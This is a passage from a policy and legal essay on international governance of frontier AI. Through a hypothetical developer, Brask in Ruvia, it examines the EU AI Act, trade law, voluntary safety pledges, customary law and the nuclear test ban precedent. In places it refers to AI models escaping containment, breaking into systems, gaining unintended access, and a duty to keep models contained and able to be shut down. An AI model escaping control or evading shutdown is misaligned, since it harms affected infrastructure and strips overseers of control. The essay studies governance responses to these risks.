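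The first answer is easier to defend if the developer later sells the model in Europe. Under the official's version, the Act would apply because of a model's effects in Europe rather than its sale there, so it could cover Brask, even with no European customers, if Brask's model escaped and damaged a company there. That would bring the Act much closer to a universal baseline, but the Act's wording gives this reading little support. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, describes the Act as product legislation built around placing things on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, also say the current rules do not cover research, testing or development.

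A company may rely on a model internally without selling it, and Andrš argues that such a model may still fall under the Act. The Act's preamble partly supports this. It excludes a model used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If Brask used a secret model to build and run the one it sold in Europe, a regulator could argue that the secret model was essential. That argument would fail if Brask sold nothing there.

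### Withdrawal, open weights and state developers

A developer can also avoid a market's rules by withholding its models there. In 2024 Meta withheld its new models that process images as well as text from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, a business that still builds the model into a product there takes on the provider's duties. This rule protects European customers, but it does nothing about Brask's training run in Ruvia or a thief who uses the model against a European power grid.

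The strongest penalty has the same weakness, because it removes the developer from the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also respond to a restriction by claiming to have fixed the problem or by switching to another model. The threat of losing market access therefore works best on companies that need European customers. It would have little effect on a developer with a large home market or an investor willing to wait for returns.

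Arab48 reports that an open licence does not exempt a developer from its legal duties if its model has systemic risk. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model from the market, but this remedy is weak because anyone can download open weights, and the Commission could not recover the copies already in circulation.

A state-owned company that sells a chatbot in Europe has the same duties as a private one, but the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Trager and colleagues also exclude AI that a state builds for these purposes under its direct authority. They expect the serious risks to arise first in the private sector and arms control to take longer. Market rules would have little effect on military laboratories that sell nothing, even without these exclusions.

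A developer's home government can also hinder foreign regulators. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders, according to The New Indian Express. An EU official told the news agency AFP that this could happen again. The official also admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because it depends on their technology.

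### Trade law and other countries' objections

Trade law restricts how governments use their markets, but it probably does not forbid AI rules. Trager and colleagues point out that WTO agreements allow measures needed to protect life or essential security. To decide whether a measure was necessary, a tribunal would consider how important its aim was, how much it contributed to that aim, how much it restricted trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect import and export controls to pass this test if they follow agreed international standards and reduce the risk. Governments may find it hard to prove that the controls reduce the risk while experts still disagree about what safety tests can show.

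The closest precedent is a WTO dispute over shrimp. The United States had banned shrimp imports from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles could justify a ban, but found that the United States had applied this one unfairly, because it required every exporting country to adopt essentially the US programme and negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then began to accept different programmes that worked as well and made more effort to negotiate. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban. The forty treaty states should therefore accept a Ruvian testing law that achieves the same result by other means, and should offer Ruvia talks before they exclude Brask.

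Foreign governments may resist even a lawful rule. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU could charge foreign airlines for the emissions of whole flights to and from Europe, because the planes landed or took off there. China barred its airlines from taking part without its approval, and the US Congress authorised the American government to impose a similar ban. In November 2012 the EU announced that it would suspend the charge for flights to and from countries outside Europe. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump has already accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law.

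Smaller countries object instead that the governments of a few rich markets would be legislating for everyone. Nobody in Ruvia votes for the European Parliament, and Ruvia's market is too small for its government to impose conditions in return. The EU can answer that it regulates only what companies supply on its territory. That answer is good as long as the law applies only to companies that sell there, but weaker if effects in Europe are enough to trigger it, or if Brask can't survive without European customers.

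Trager and colleagues note that a small club of like-minded states could act faster but would have less legitimacy among other states, which might comply less. They would give states without frontier developers seats on the organisation's board, but they accept that powerful states may demand extra influence before joining.

The AI Act requires developers to address systemic risks at Union level, so if Brask's model endangered only a power grid in a poor country outside the EU, the Commission might have no clear basis for acting.

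According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Virkkunen said in November 2026 that the EU was still pursuing global AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, because incidents like the one at Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

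## Voluntary commitments and soft law

A developer can promise to follow safety rules without waiting for its government. Brask could sign a pledge even though Ruvia has refused the testing treaty and the EU's AI Act does not normally apply to a company with no European customers. Since 2023, governments have collected many such pledges from developers. Governments have also adopted legally nonbinding declarations and codes of their own.

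### The case for relying on pledges

Governments and companies can agree on a non-binding text quickly. A group of leaders called for tighter control of frontier models on 21 September 2026, and seven weeks later six governments and ten companies signed a joint declaration in Paris. That same month, after years of talks in Geneva, the parties to the weapons convention set a 2028 deadline for writing an instrument that may not be binding.

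A voluntary code can also be more precise than a law. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary companion to the Act, gives signatories two days to send a first report if their model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach.

Precise rules go out of date, as compute thresholds do when training methods improve, so someone has to be able to change them. A treaty amendment normally binds only the parties that accept it, whereas a voluntary code's drafters can publish a new edition. Early rules may also be wrong, because nobody yet knows which safety tests work best. Companies that try different methods and publish the results give legislators options.

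The best argument for pledges is that they can cover a developer whose home state would never join a treaty, which is the hard case that Brask represents. Developers cannot ordinarily become parties to a treaty themselves. But Zhipu, a Chinese developer, signed the same commitments as OpenAI and Google in 2024, although China cannot yet sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

It can do so only if Brask is willing to sign, which seems unlikely for a developer that has skipped testing to save money.

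### The Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By February 2025 the British government listed twenty signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and three Chinese developers.

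Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to explain how it planned to stay below them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company was to publish a safety framework covering all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

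The last resort in these commitments is stricter than anything in the American state laws, but the companies choose their own thresholds. Brask could decide that a model is intolerable only if it could shut down every power grid on a continent, and then release one that could shut down all the power grids in a single country.

The G7 governments published the Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023. It lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, including testing, security, incident reporting and labelling AI-generated content. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, added a reporting framework. Companies answer a common set of questions about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations had reported by the framework's first review later that year.

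Asking every company the same questions makes their answers easier to compare, and a vague answer is slightly embarrassing beside a rival's detailed one. However, the companies report on themselves, and the framework has no inspectors to check what they write. In 2026 the G7 commended a revised version of the framework as a way to make companies' risk assessments and reports more consistent. It also welcomed new members from developing countries to the wider group of governments that supports the process.

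### Three texts from the autumn of 2026

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) listed 22 leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission when it appeared on 21 September. A day later, the Dutch government's version listed 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

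The leaders wanted companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crossed a capability threshold. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding and neither specifies the thresholds nor creates the institution. Mandatory testing would also require legislation, because a company cannot impose it on its competitors.

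The White House accord followed on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a single page with President Trump, who described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
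- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the outside evaluator.

The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two companies could both comply after audits of very different quality. *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, finds little in the four layers that the leading developers had not already promised. It gives more weight to a sentence under which the companies will meet regularly to set standards. Competitors that agree to slow down or hold back products may breach antitrust law, and a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of doing so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,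 has said the government would need to issue a narrow waiver before companies could coordinate on the pace of development. If the accord works as that waiver, that effect could matter more than the audits, but the courts would decide whether it does, and a one-page text with no legal force is a weak defence.

Both governments and companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Early reports counted seven. The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands also signed, as did four research and civil society groups. The British and Japanese governments took part in the meeting but did not sign. According to Libnanews, Japan's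 prime minister stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering dangerous misuse and loss of control, and a public repository for non-sensitive findings. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists the more specific commitments. Developers will publish what they know about their models' abilities and risks, help qualified outsiders evaluate them, and build in ways to interrupt the models. Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Research on responsible AI has mostly neglected this question of liability.

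The Paris call still relies heavily on national law. In one clause, signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. A company in France has such standards to meet, but Ruvia has established none, so the clause would probably add nothing to what Brask already does if it signed.

Even the wording is not quite settled. The French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), lists verification among the areas where participants agreed they needed immediate results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. Treaty negotiators settle on an authentic text to make clear which version the parties accepted.

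| Text | Who had joined, by the latest list | What it contains | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | 20 companies (February 2025) | Risk thresholds; no development or deployment if risks stay above them | Companies publish their own frameworks |
| Hiroshima code (October 2023) | G7 governments; 20 organisations had reported (2025) | Eleven actions on testing, security, reporting and other subjects | Published answers to common questions |
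| Call for Control (September 2026) | Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission (22 September 2026) | Requests to companies, governments and UN members | None specified |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies and the US president (29 September 2026) | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside evaluator, a board committee | Regular meetings of the companies |
| Paris call (November 2026) | Six governments, ten companies, four other groups (9 November 2026) | Common evaluations, incident alerts, ways to interrupt models | A public repository; no timetable or sanctions |

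Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris call. All six companies in the accord had also joined the Seoul commitments by February 2025, so Google and Meta have made promises about severe risks even though they did not sign the Paris call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French campaign group CeSIA that the call lacks enforcement power. It also notes that the companies did not agree on any shared limits for risk.

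### How well companies have kept their promises

The most careful measurement concerns an older set of eight commitments, which seven companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023. Nine more companies had joined them a year later. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect unreleased model weights against theft, let outsiders report flaws, and publish their systems' abilities and limits.

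*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scores the sixteen companies on the eight commitments, using a detailed rubric and public evidence that they met each item. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven scored zero on that commitment, so the other five averaged about 54 percent.

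These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A developer with excellent security that never described it would score zero, and some companies have good reasons to withhold details that could help thieves. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise they cannot check, so Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they are meeting each commitment in a verifiable form. The low score on model weight security matters particularly for a baseline, because a stolen model can cause harm in any country.

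The record on the Seoul commitments is also mixed. METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models, compared companies' published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found frameworks from twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories. None of the three Chinese signatories was among the twelve. Some of the frameworks, including Anthropic's, are older than the Seoul commitments. Still, there were no public frameworks before 2023, and twelve is more than any treaty negotiation on frontier AI has produced.

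In August 2025, sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March but published safety information about the model only some weeks later. Google said it was fulfilling its commitments. The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing such information, and no court or regulator has authority to interpret it.

CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that in October 2026 around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, judged voluntary commitments insufficient after that year's break-ins by AI models. They want an international body to set standards for containing models that are good at hacking and to keep a register of serious security incidents. Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, did not sign their call. He regards the incidents mainly as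 engineering failures, although engineering failures would also be a reason for better engineering standards.

Home governments can also obstruct a developer that is willing to keep its commitments. According to CNA, the Trump administration had blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, and lifted the block only on 11 October 2026. Outside evaluation is central to nearly all the recent pledges, but a developer may need its own government's permission to offer it to a foreign institute.

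### Anthropic's pause pledge

A company can usually change a public promise on its own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. Supporters of voluntary pledges often cited the policy as evidence that a developer would accept real limits without a law.

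Anthropic's rewritten safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

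A serious argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the less careful ones may end up with the most advanced models, and the world may be no safer. But this argument applies in almost every close race, which is when developers are most tempted to skip precautions and when the old pledge would have been most useful. The new policy no longer requires a pause in those circumstances.

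Anthropic's policy change was lawful and public, and outsiders could compare the two versions, which is better than quietly ignoring a promise. But nobody outside the company had to agree to it. Anthropic had also promised at Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. A critic might argue that the new policy is hard to reconcile with that promise. Anthropic might answer that the Seoul text lets it define the thresholds, and no institution exists to settle the disagreement.

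Because a pledge is flexible, it is easy to weaken as well as improve. Lawyers can limit that flexibility in several ways while keeping the technical work.

### How a pledge becomes binding

A legislature can copy a pledge into a statute. The Seoul companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and California now requires large frontier developers to publish one and follow it, and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. But the law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore still delete a promise to pause, though it would have to keep the promise until then and explain the deletion afterwards. Elsewhere in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can already use general consumer protection law against a company that deceives customers about its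 own practices. The White House accord also leaves room for legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

A regulator can also give a voluntary code legal effects. Independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice in consultation with hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and covers four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Strategic Foresight Group's proposed Compact has nearly the same list. Signatories to the Code must write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model.

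About two dozen companies signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice within weeks of its publication, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta's refusal did not release it from the AI Act. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance some other way. The Commission takes a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, and it may formally approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. This is the most successful combination of voluntary commitments and binding law so far, because engineers can argue about the details while a regulator backs the result. It works only where a statute comes first, so Ruvia would have to pass one, or Brask would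 have to enter the European market.

Courts can use pledges without new legislation. In common law countries, a person harmed by someone's failure to take reasonable care can sue for negligence. To decide what was reasonable, judges often look at what others in the same business do. If twenty developers have promised to test for dangerous abilities and most do so, a company that ran no tests will struggle to claim that testing was impractical.

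Common practice is only evidence of reasonable care, and judges can demand more. In the classic American example, the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings and lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off the east coast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners liable, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Keeping weak pledges would therefore not necessarily protect AI developers from liability.

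A hospital that lost patients in a blackout could use this reasoning against Brask, but it would have to prove that the model caused the blackout and that better testing or security would have prevented it. Brask would blame the criminals who used the model. The hospital would also need a court with jurisdiction over Brask and a way to collect damages in Ruvia. Because plaintiffs in a negligence case can quote a company's own policy against it, cautious lawyers may advise developers to promise less.

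Contracts can bind a developer more directly. A bank that buys access to Brask's model could require Brask to keep to the Seoul commitments, allow an annual audit and report any theft within two days. Insurers, investors and cloud providers could insist on similar terms. Brask could not change those terms alone. If the contract sent disputes to arbitration, the bank could enforce an award in the more than 170 states that have joined the 1958 New York Convention on arbitral awards, a group that may well include Ruvia.

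A contract is a good way to reach a developer whose government has no interest in AI safety, but normally only the parties can enforce it. The hospital in the blackout bought nothing from Brask, and the bank might accept a discount instead of suing. Governments are large customers and could do more for the public by buying only from developers that accept an agreed set of safety terms.

States can turn a non-binding text into a treaty. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on how states should notify each other of nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union was slow to warn its neighbours after the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986. States then used the guidelines as the basis for a binding convention on early notification, which they adopted that September.

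Diplomats could write AI incident reporting into a treaty, as they did with the voluntary guidelines for reporting nuclear accidents, if they had a tested format ready. The Paris signatories agreed to strengthen early warnings and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color. A few years of voluntary reports would show which incidents are worth reporting and how much detail governments need. But the nuclear guidelines became law after the Chernobyl disaster, and the convention still binds only the states that joined it.

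Some campaigners think governments should concentrate on laws they already have. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, told a news agency that a global agreement would take years, during which companies would carry on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences or fines in the billions, would quickly end companies' irresponsible behaviour. That may be true of developers within reach of European and American prosecutors, but the argument doesn't cover Brask, which might still be willing to sign a contract.

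### Why company practice does not make custom

If nearly all frontier developers kept their pledges to test their models and report their accidents, the practice might eventually seem to become customary international law and bind the rest, without any of these steps.

OpenAI's voluntary commitments would not create customary international law, because custom comes mainly from the conduct of states. OpenAI has no authority to accept an obligation for the United States, let alone for Ruvia. The International Law Commission applies the same principle to the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose work on the law of war carries far more weight with governments than any company's policy. The Commission accepts that the committee's statements may shape what states do, but does not count them as practice in themselves.

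Voluntary pledges would also lack *opinio juris*, since a company that calls its commitments voluntary denies that the law requires them. For example, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in February 2026 by publishing a new policy, which it could not have done if it had thought international law required it to pause.

The governments that signed the Call for Control and the Paris call differ in that their official statements can count as evidence of what states believe the law to be. However, the leaders in September called for mandatory testing and asked UN members to explore a new institution, which suggests they did not think the law already required testing. The same text also insists that states and companies develop and use AI in line with international law. This supports existing duties, such as due diligence, but adds no new duty to test.

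Company practice can still help indirectly if parliaments copy pledges into statutes, which count as state practice. Ten years of voluntary testing by Brask's competitors would also make it harder for Ruvia to argue, in a dispute about due diligence, that it could not reasonably have required Brask to test. The claim against Ruvia would be based on its own failure to regulate, not on a rule those companies had created.

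## Can a baseline be separated from agreements among states?

Treaty advocates and separatists (people who think a baseline can stand apart from any treaty) want similar things from Brask. Both would have it test its model, guard the weights and keep a way to switch the system off. They disagree about whether such rules can exist before states have agreed on them. That disagreement contains three questions:

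- Content: can someone say what the rule requires without relying on the text of a treaty?
- Legal force: can the rule bind Ruvia through another source, such as custom?
- Application: can anyone decide a real case under the rule without inspectors, a secretariat or a court that a treaty created?

A norm can be independent of agreements among states in one respect but not in another. The rules on the exclusive economic zone took their detailed content from a treaty but bound states as custom before that treaty was in force. A company's safety pledge has content but no legal force. The International Law Commission accepts that a customary rule can exist while states still dispute its precise content. This helps those who would separate a baseline from such agreements, because they can claim that a duty exists before its details are settled.

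### How a treaty rule can bind an outsider

The leading case on how a treaty rule becomes custom concerned the bed of the North Sea. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to fix their boundaries with West Germany by equidistance, which draws a line where every point is equally far from the nearest points of two coasts. Article 6 of a 1958 convention on the continental shelf contained this method, but West Germany had not ratified the convention. Its coast bends inwards, so equidistance would have left it with a small share of the seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the method had become customary law and bound West Germany anyway.

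The ICJ (1969) agreed that a treaty rule can become custom, but it set conditions:

1. The rule must be of a "fundamentally norm-creating character", as the summary in *North Sea Continental Shelf cases* quotes the judgment, so that it could serve as a general rule of law.
2. State practice must be extensive and virtually uniform, and must include the states whose interests the rule specially affects.
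3. States must act in a way that shows they believe the law requires it.

The court added that very widespread and representative participation in a treaty might be enough by itself, even after only a short period, if it included the specially affected states.

Article 6 did not easily meet the first condition. It required states to seek agreement before using equidistance, and it made an exception for "special circumstances", whose meaning states still disputed. It also allowed reservations, which let a state join a treaty but opt out of part of it.

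The evidence of state practice was also weak. Denmark and the Netherlands cited some fifteen boundaries that followed the equidistance method, but over half the states concerned had joined the convention or soon did, so they were presumably just applying it. The others might have chosen the method for convenience. The court also recalled a 1927 judgment, under which a state's restraint counts towards custom only if the state was conscious of a duty to hold back.

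The forty-state testing treaty would face the same difficulties. A duty to test dangerous models could serve as a general rule, but a court might doubt this if the treaty let each party choose its own threshold. The Council of Europe's AI convention has a similar weakness, because each party decides how to deal with private developers.

The forty states' testing laws would also prove little about custom, since those states would be carrying out their treaty. A lawyer with a claim against Ruvia would need to find states outside the treaty that required tests because they thought international law obliged them to. Each new party would leave fewer outside states to examine, until membership became so wide that it might be evidence of custom by itself.

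That membership would have to include the specially affected states. For frontier AI, these surely include the United States and China, where most of the developers work. A country whose power grid Brask's model could attack might also claim to be specially affected. But with no developer to regulate, it could do little except protest.

### The nuclear testing precedent

Nuclear testing is the best precedent for the view that a baseline can be separated from agreements among states. Governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than twelve in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). North Korea conducted six of these, and no other country is known to have tested this century. Yet the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions,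 has never entered into force.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The treaty still has wide support, with 188 signatories and 179 ratifications according to Gungor (2026) in *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*.

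Some of the restraint began before the treaty. The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in October 1990 (Comănescu, 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*), and the United States in 1992. At the UN in 1996, 158 states voted for the treaty and only India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it (Peace and Health Blog, 2026). India never signed it and tested in 1998, but has kept a voluntary moratorium since then, so a state can evidently observe a ban it has not agreed to.

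It is much less clear that the law requires this restraint. George Bunn, a former lawyer for the US arms control agency, argued in 1999 that a norm against testing already existed, at least as a political commitment, based on states' moratoria, the reasons they gave and the condemnation that tests attracted. *The (Il?)legality of Nuclear Weapons Tests Under International Law* (Rietiker, 2017) discusses Bunn's argument but finds no convincing case for a general legal ban. A 1963 treaty prohibits its 126 parties from testing in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and customary law may prohibit these tests too. But a state could fairly easily deny that customary law covers underground tests. Carlson (2019) likewise calls the customary status of the full ban "disputable".

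The UN Security Council's choice of words supports these doubts. It has condemned North Korea's nuclear tests as a threat to peace, but Rietiker finds that it has not declared such tests illegal in themselves. By contrast, it condemned the use of chemical weapons in Syria in 2013 and expressly called it a violation of international law. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention at the time of the attack, although it was a party to a 1925 protocol against using such weapons.

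The nuclear powers' statements also weaken the claim that they feel a legal duty. In November 2026 a Russian envoy described the moratoria as national and voluntary, and promised proportionate countermeasures if another country tested. Russia's deputy foreign minister had earlier said Russia would resume testing only if Washington did first, according to Associated Press' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). A government that will refrain from testing only while its rivals do seems to be describing a bargain. China's language is a little closer to law. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, China has appealed to a "global consensus on the ban on nuclear testing", though it also spoke of a moratorium.

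Signatories may have a narrower legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Kimball (2025), in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, treats all signatories as bound by it. Rietiker is less sure, because the duty binds a state that has ratified only if entry into force is not "unduly delayed", and he thinks it has been. A state that has only signed remains bound until it makes clear that it will not join. On this reading, France, which has ratified, may be freer to test than China, which has not. Even on Kimball's reading, the duty does not bind India, Pakistan or North Korea, because they have not signed.

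### What the monitoring system contributed

The treaty's signatories began building its monitoring network without waiting for the treaty to take effect. By February 2026 the network had 307 certified facilities of a planned 337, which detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and sample for radioactive particles. The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, according to CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs it. After the first three tests, Johnson (2013) concluded in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice* that the system had proved its worth.

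This is evidence that treaty institutions can work before a treaty is in force. A government considering a secret test has to expect that it will be detected, and its rivals can be reassured without relying entirely on their own spies.

A dispute about China showed the network's limits. In February 2026 the United States alleged that China had conducted a nuclear explosion at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. According to *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026), the United States also alleged that China had muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground chamber. An American official cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan.

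The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. On that day it recorded two very small events, twelve seconds apart, both far below that level. CTBTO said it could not determine their cause from this data alone. China denied the charge, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) quoted an earlier CTBTO statement that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. The treaty would allow inspectors to visit the site, but only once it is in force.

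Monitoring therefore settled the easy cases, where the explosion was large and North Korea announced it anyway. It did not resolve the dispute over a small event, because both governments could cite the monitoring data.

### What nuclear testing does not show

The precedent shows that a norm can hold without a treaty in force, but not that it can hold without agreement among states. Governments negotiated the text, voted for it, signed it and created the body that built the network. Frontier AI has no comparable text. Those who think a baseline can be separated from agreements among states can fairly say that diplomats might write such a text without waiting for every ratification, but they would then concede much of what treaty advocates want.

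The nuclear powers also gave up less than an AI developer would by stopping large training runs, its main way of making better models. The treaty does not cover computer simulations or subcritical tests, which stop short of a nuclear explosion, and Evans points out that these can keep existing weapons safe and reliable. Kimball reports that the heads of the American weapons laboratories do not consider explosive tests necessary for this. The restraint may have lasted partly because the countries with the most test data no longer needed more.

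Training runs are also harder to detect than large explosions, which shake the ground on other continents. A training run takes place in a building full of chips that uses a lot of electricity. Satellites may find the building, but they can't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one for customers.

The testing norm may not last. In October 2025 President Trump told the Defense Department to resume testing on an "equal basis" with Russia and China. That year, in a UN General Assembly committee, the United States cast the only vote against a resolution supporting the treaty. It explained that it was not pursuing ratification, which could be read as the clear statement that ends a signatory's duty. A test by a major power would strengthen the legal claim if other states called the test unlawful, and weaken it if they objected only that the test was unwise.

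### Three candidate norms

How well a baseline can be separated from agreements among states depends heavily on the rule. The table compares a ban on assisting with biological weapons, a duty to contain a system and be able to shut it down, and a cap on training compute. The entries are judgements about the law and technology as they stood in late 2026.

| Candidate norm | Content without a new treaty | Legal force from another source | Application without new institutions |
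|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance with biological weapons | Yes, though not how much help counts | Yes, mainly from older treaties | Partly, through national courts and tests |
| Containment and shutdown | Yes as a general standard; details unsettled | Arguable, as part of due diligence | Partly, by the host state |
| Cap on training compute | No; someone must choose and revise the number | No | Hardly, except by withholding chips |

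#### No assistance with biological weapons

One baseline norm is that nobody may help anyone else acquire a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to give such help. Baker points to a similar provision in Article I of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars the recognised nuclear powers from assisting, encouraging or inducing other states to make nuclear weapons.

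Deciding how much help counts is difficult. A biology textbook is some help to a poisoner, and so is a chatbot that explains how to grow bacteria. A workable rule would probably cover help that a person could not easily find elsewhere, and testers may disagree about what that includes.

The entry on legal force is the strongest in the table. Nearly every state has joined the convention, including the United States, China and Russia, so it meets the North Sea judgment's requirement of wide participation by the states most concerned. But the convention and Resolution 1540 came from agreements among states, so the norm does not need a new AI treaty, though it still depends on existing treaties. National prosecutors can apply the norm without new inspectors if they can prove what a developer knew.

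It is unsettled whether carelessly releasing a model breaches the duty. The convention's parties could largely settle this by jointly declaring that their obligation to prevent biological weapons covers AI models. Statutes to that effect in the main AI countries would also be good evidence, if the governments said they were carrying out the convention. To find out whether the norm can be applied without a central inspectorate, several national institutes could test the same models separately. If they usually agreed on which models gave dangerous help, those who think the baseline can be separated from agreements among states could fairly claim that no inspectorate is needed.

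#### Containment and shutdown

The core of this duty is also easy to state: a developer must keep its system from running anywhere the developer has not authorised, and must be able to stop it. Legislators have already written a similar rule. Druzin and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires certain AI systems to have a means of safe deactivation, but they question how well such mechanisms would work in practice.

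Open models are the hard case because a strict duty would forbid their release, and some governments may want an exception. The North Sea court counted an exception of disputed scope against Article 6, and a similar exception could count against this rule too.

No state practice yet supports a separate customary rule on shutdown. It is better to argue that shutdown is part of a state's duty of due diligence, since a state can hardly claim it took reasonable care if it let Brask run a dangerous system with no way to stop it. The ICJ applied that duty to environmental harm in its climate opinion, and a court would still have to extend it to other kinds of harm.

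Ruvia could apply the rule by itself. It could send an inspector to Brask's data centre, order a shutdown without warning and see how long it took. Other states could not check this from abroad. They might learn of an escape when the system reached their networks, by which time the duty would already have failed.

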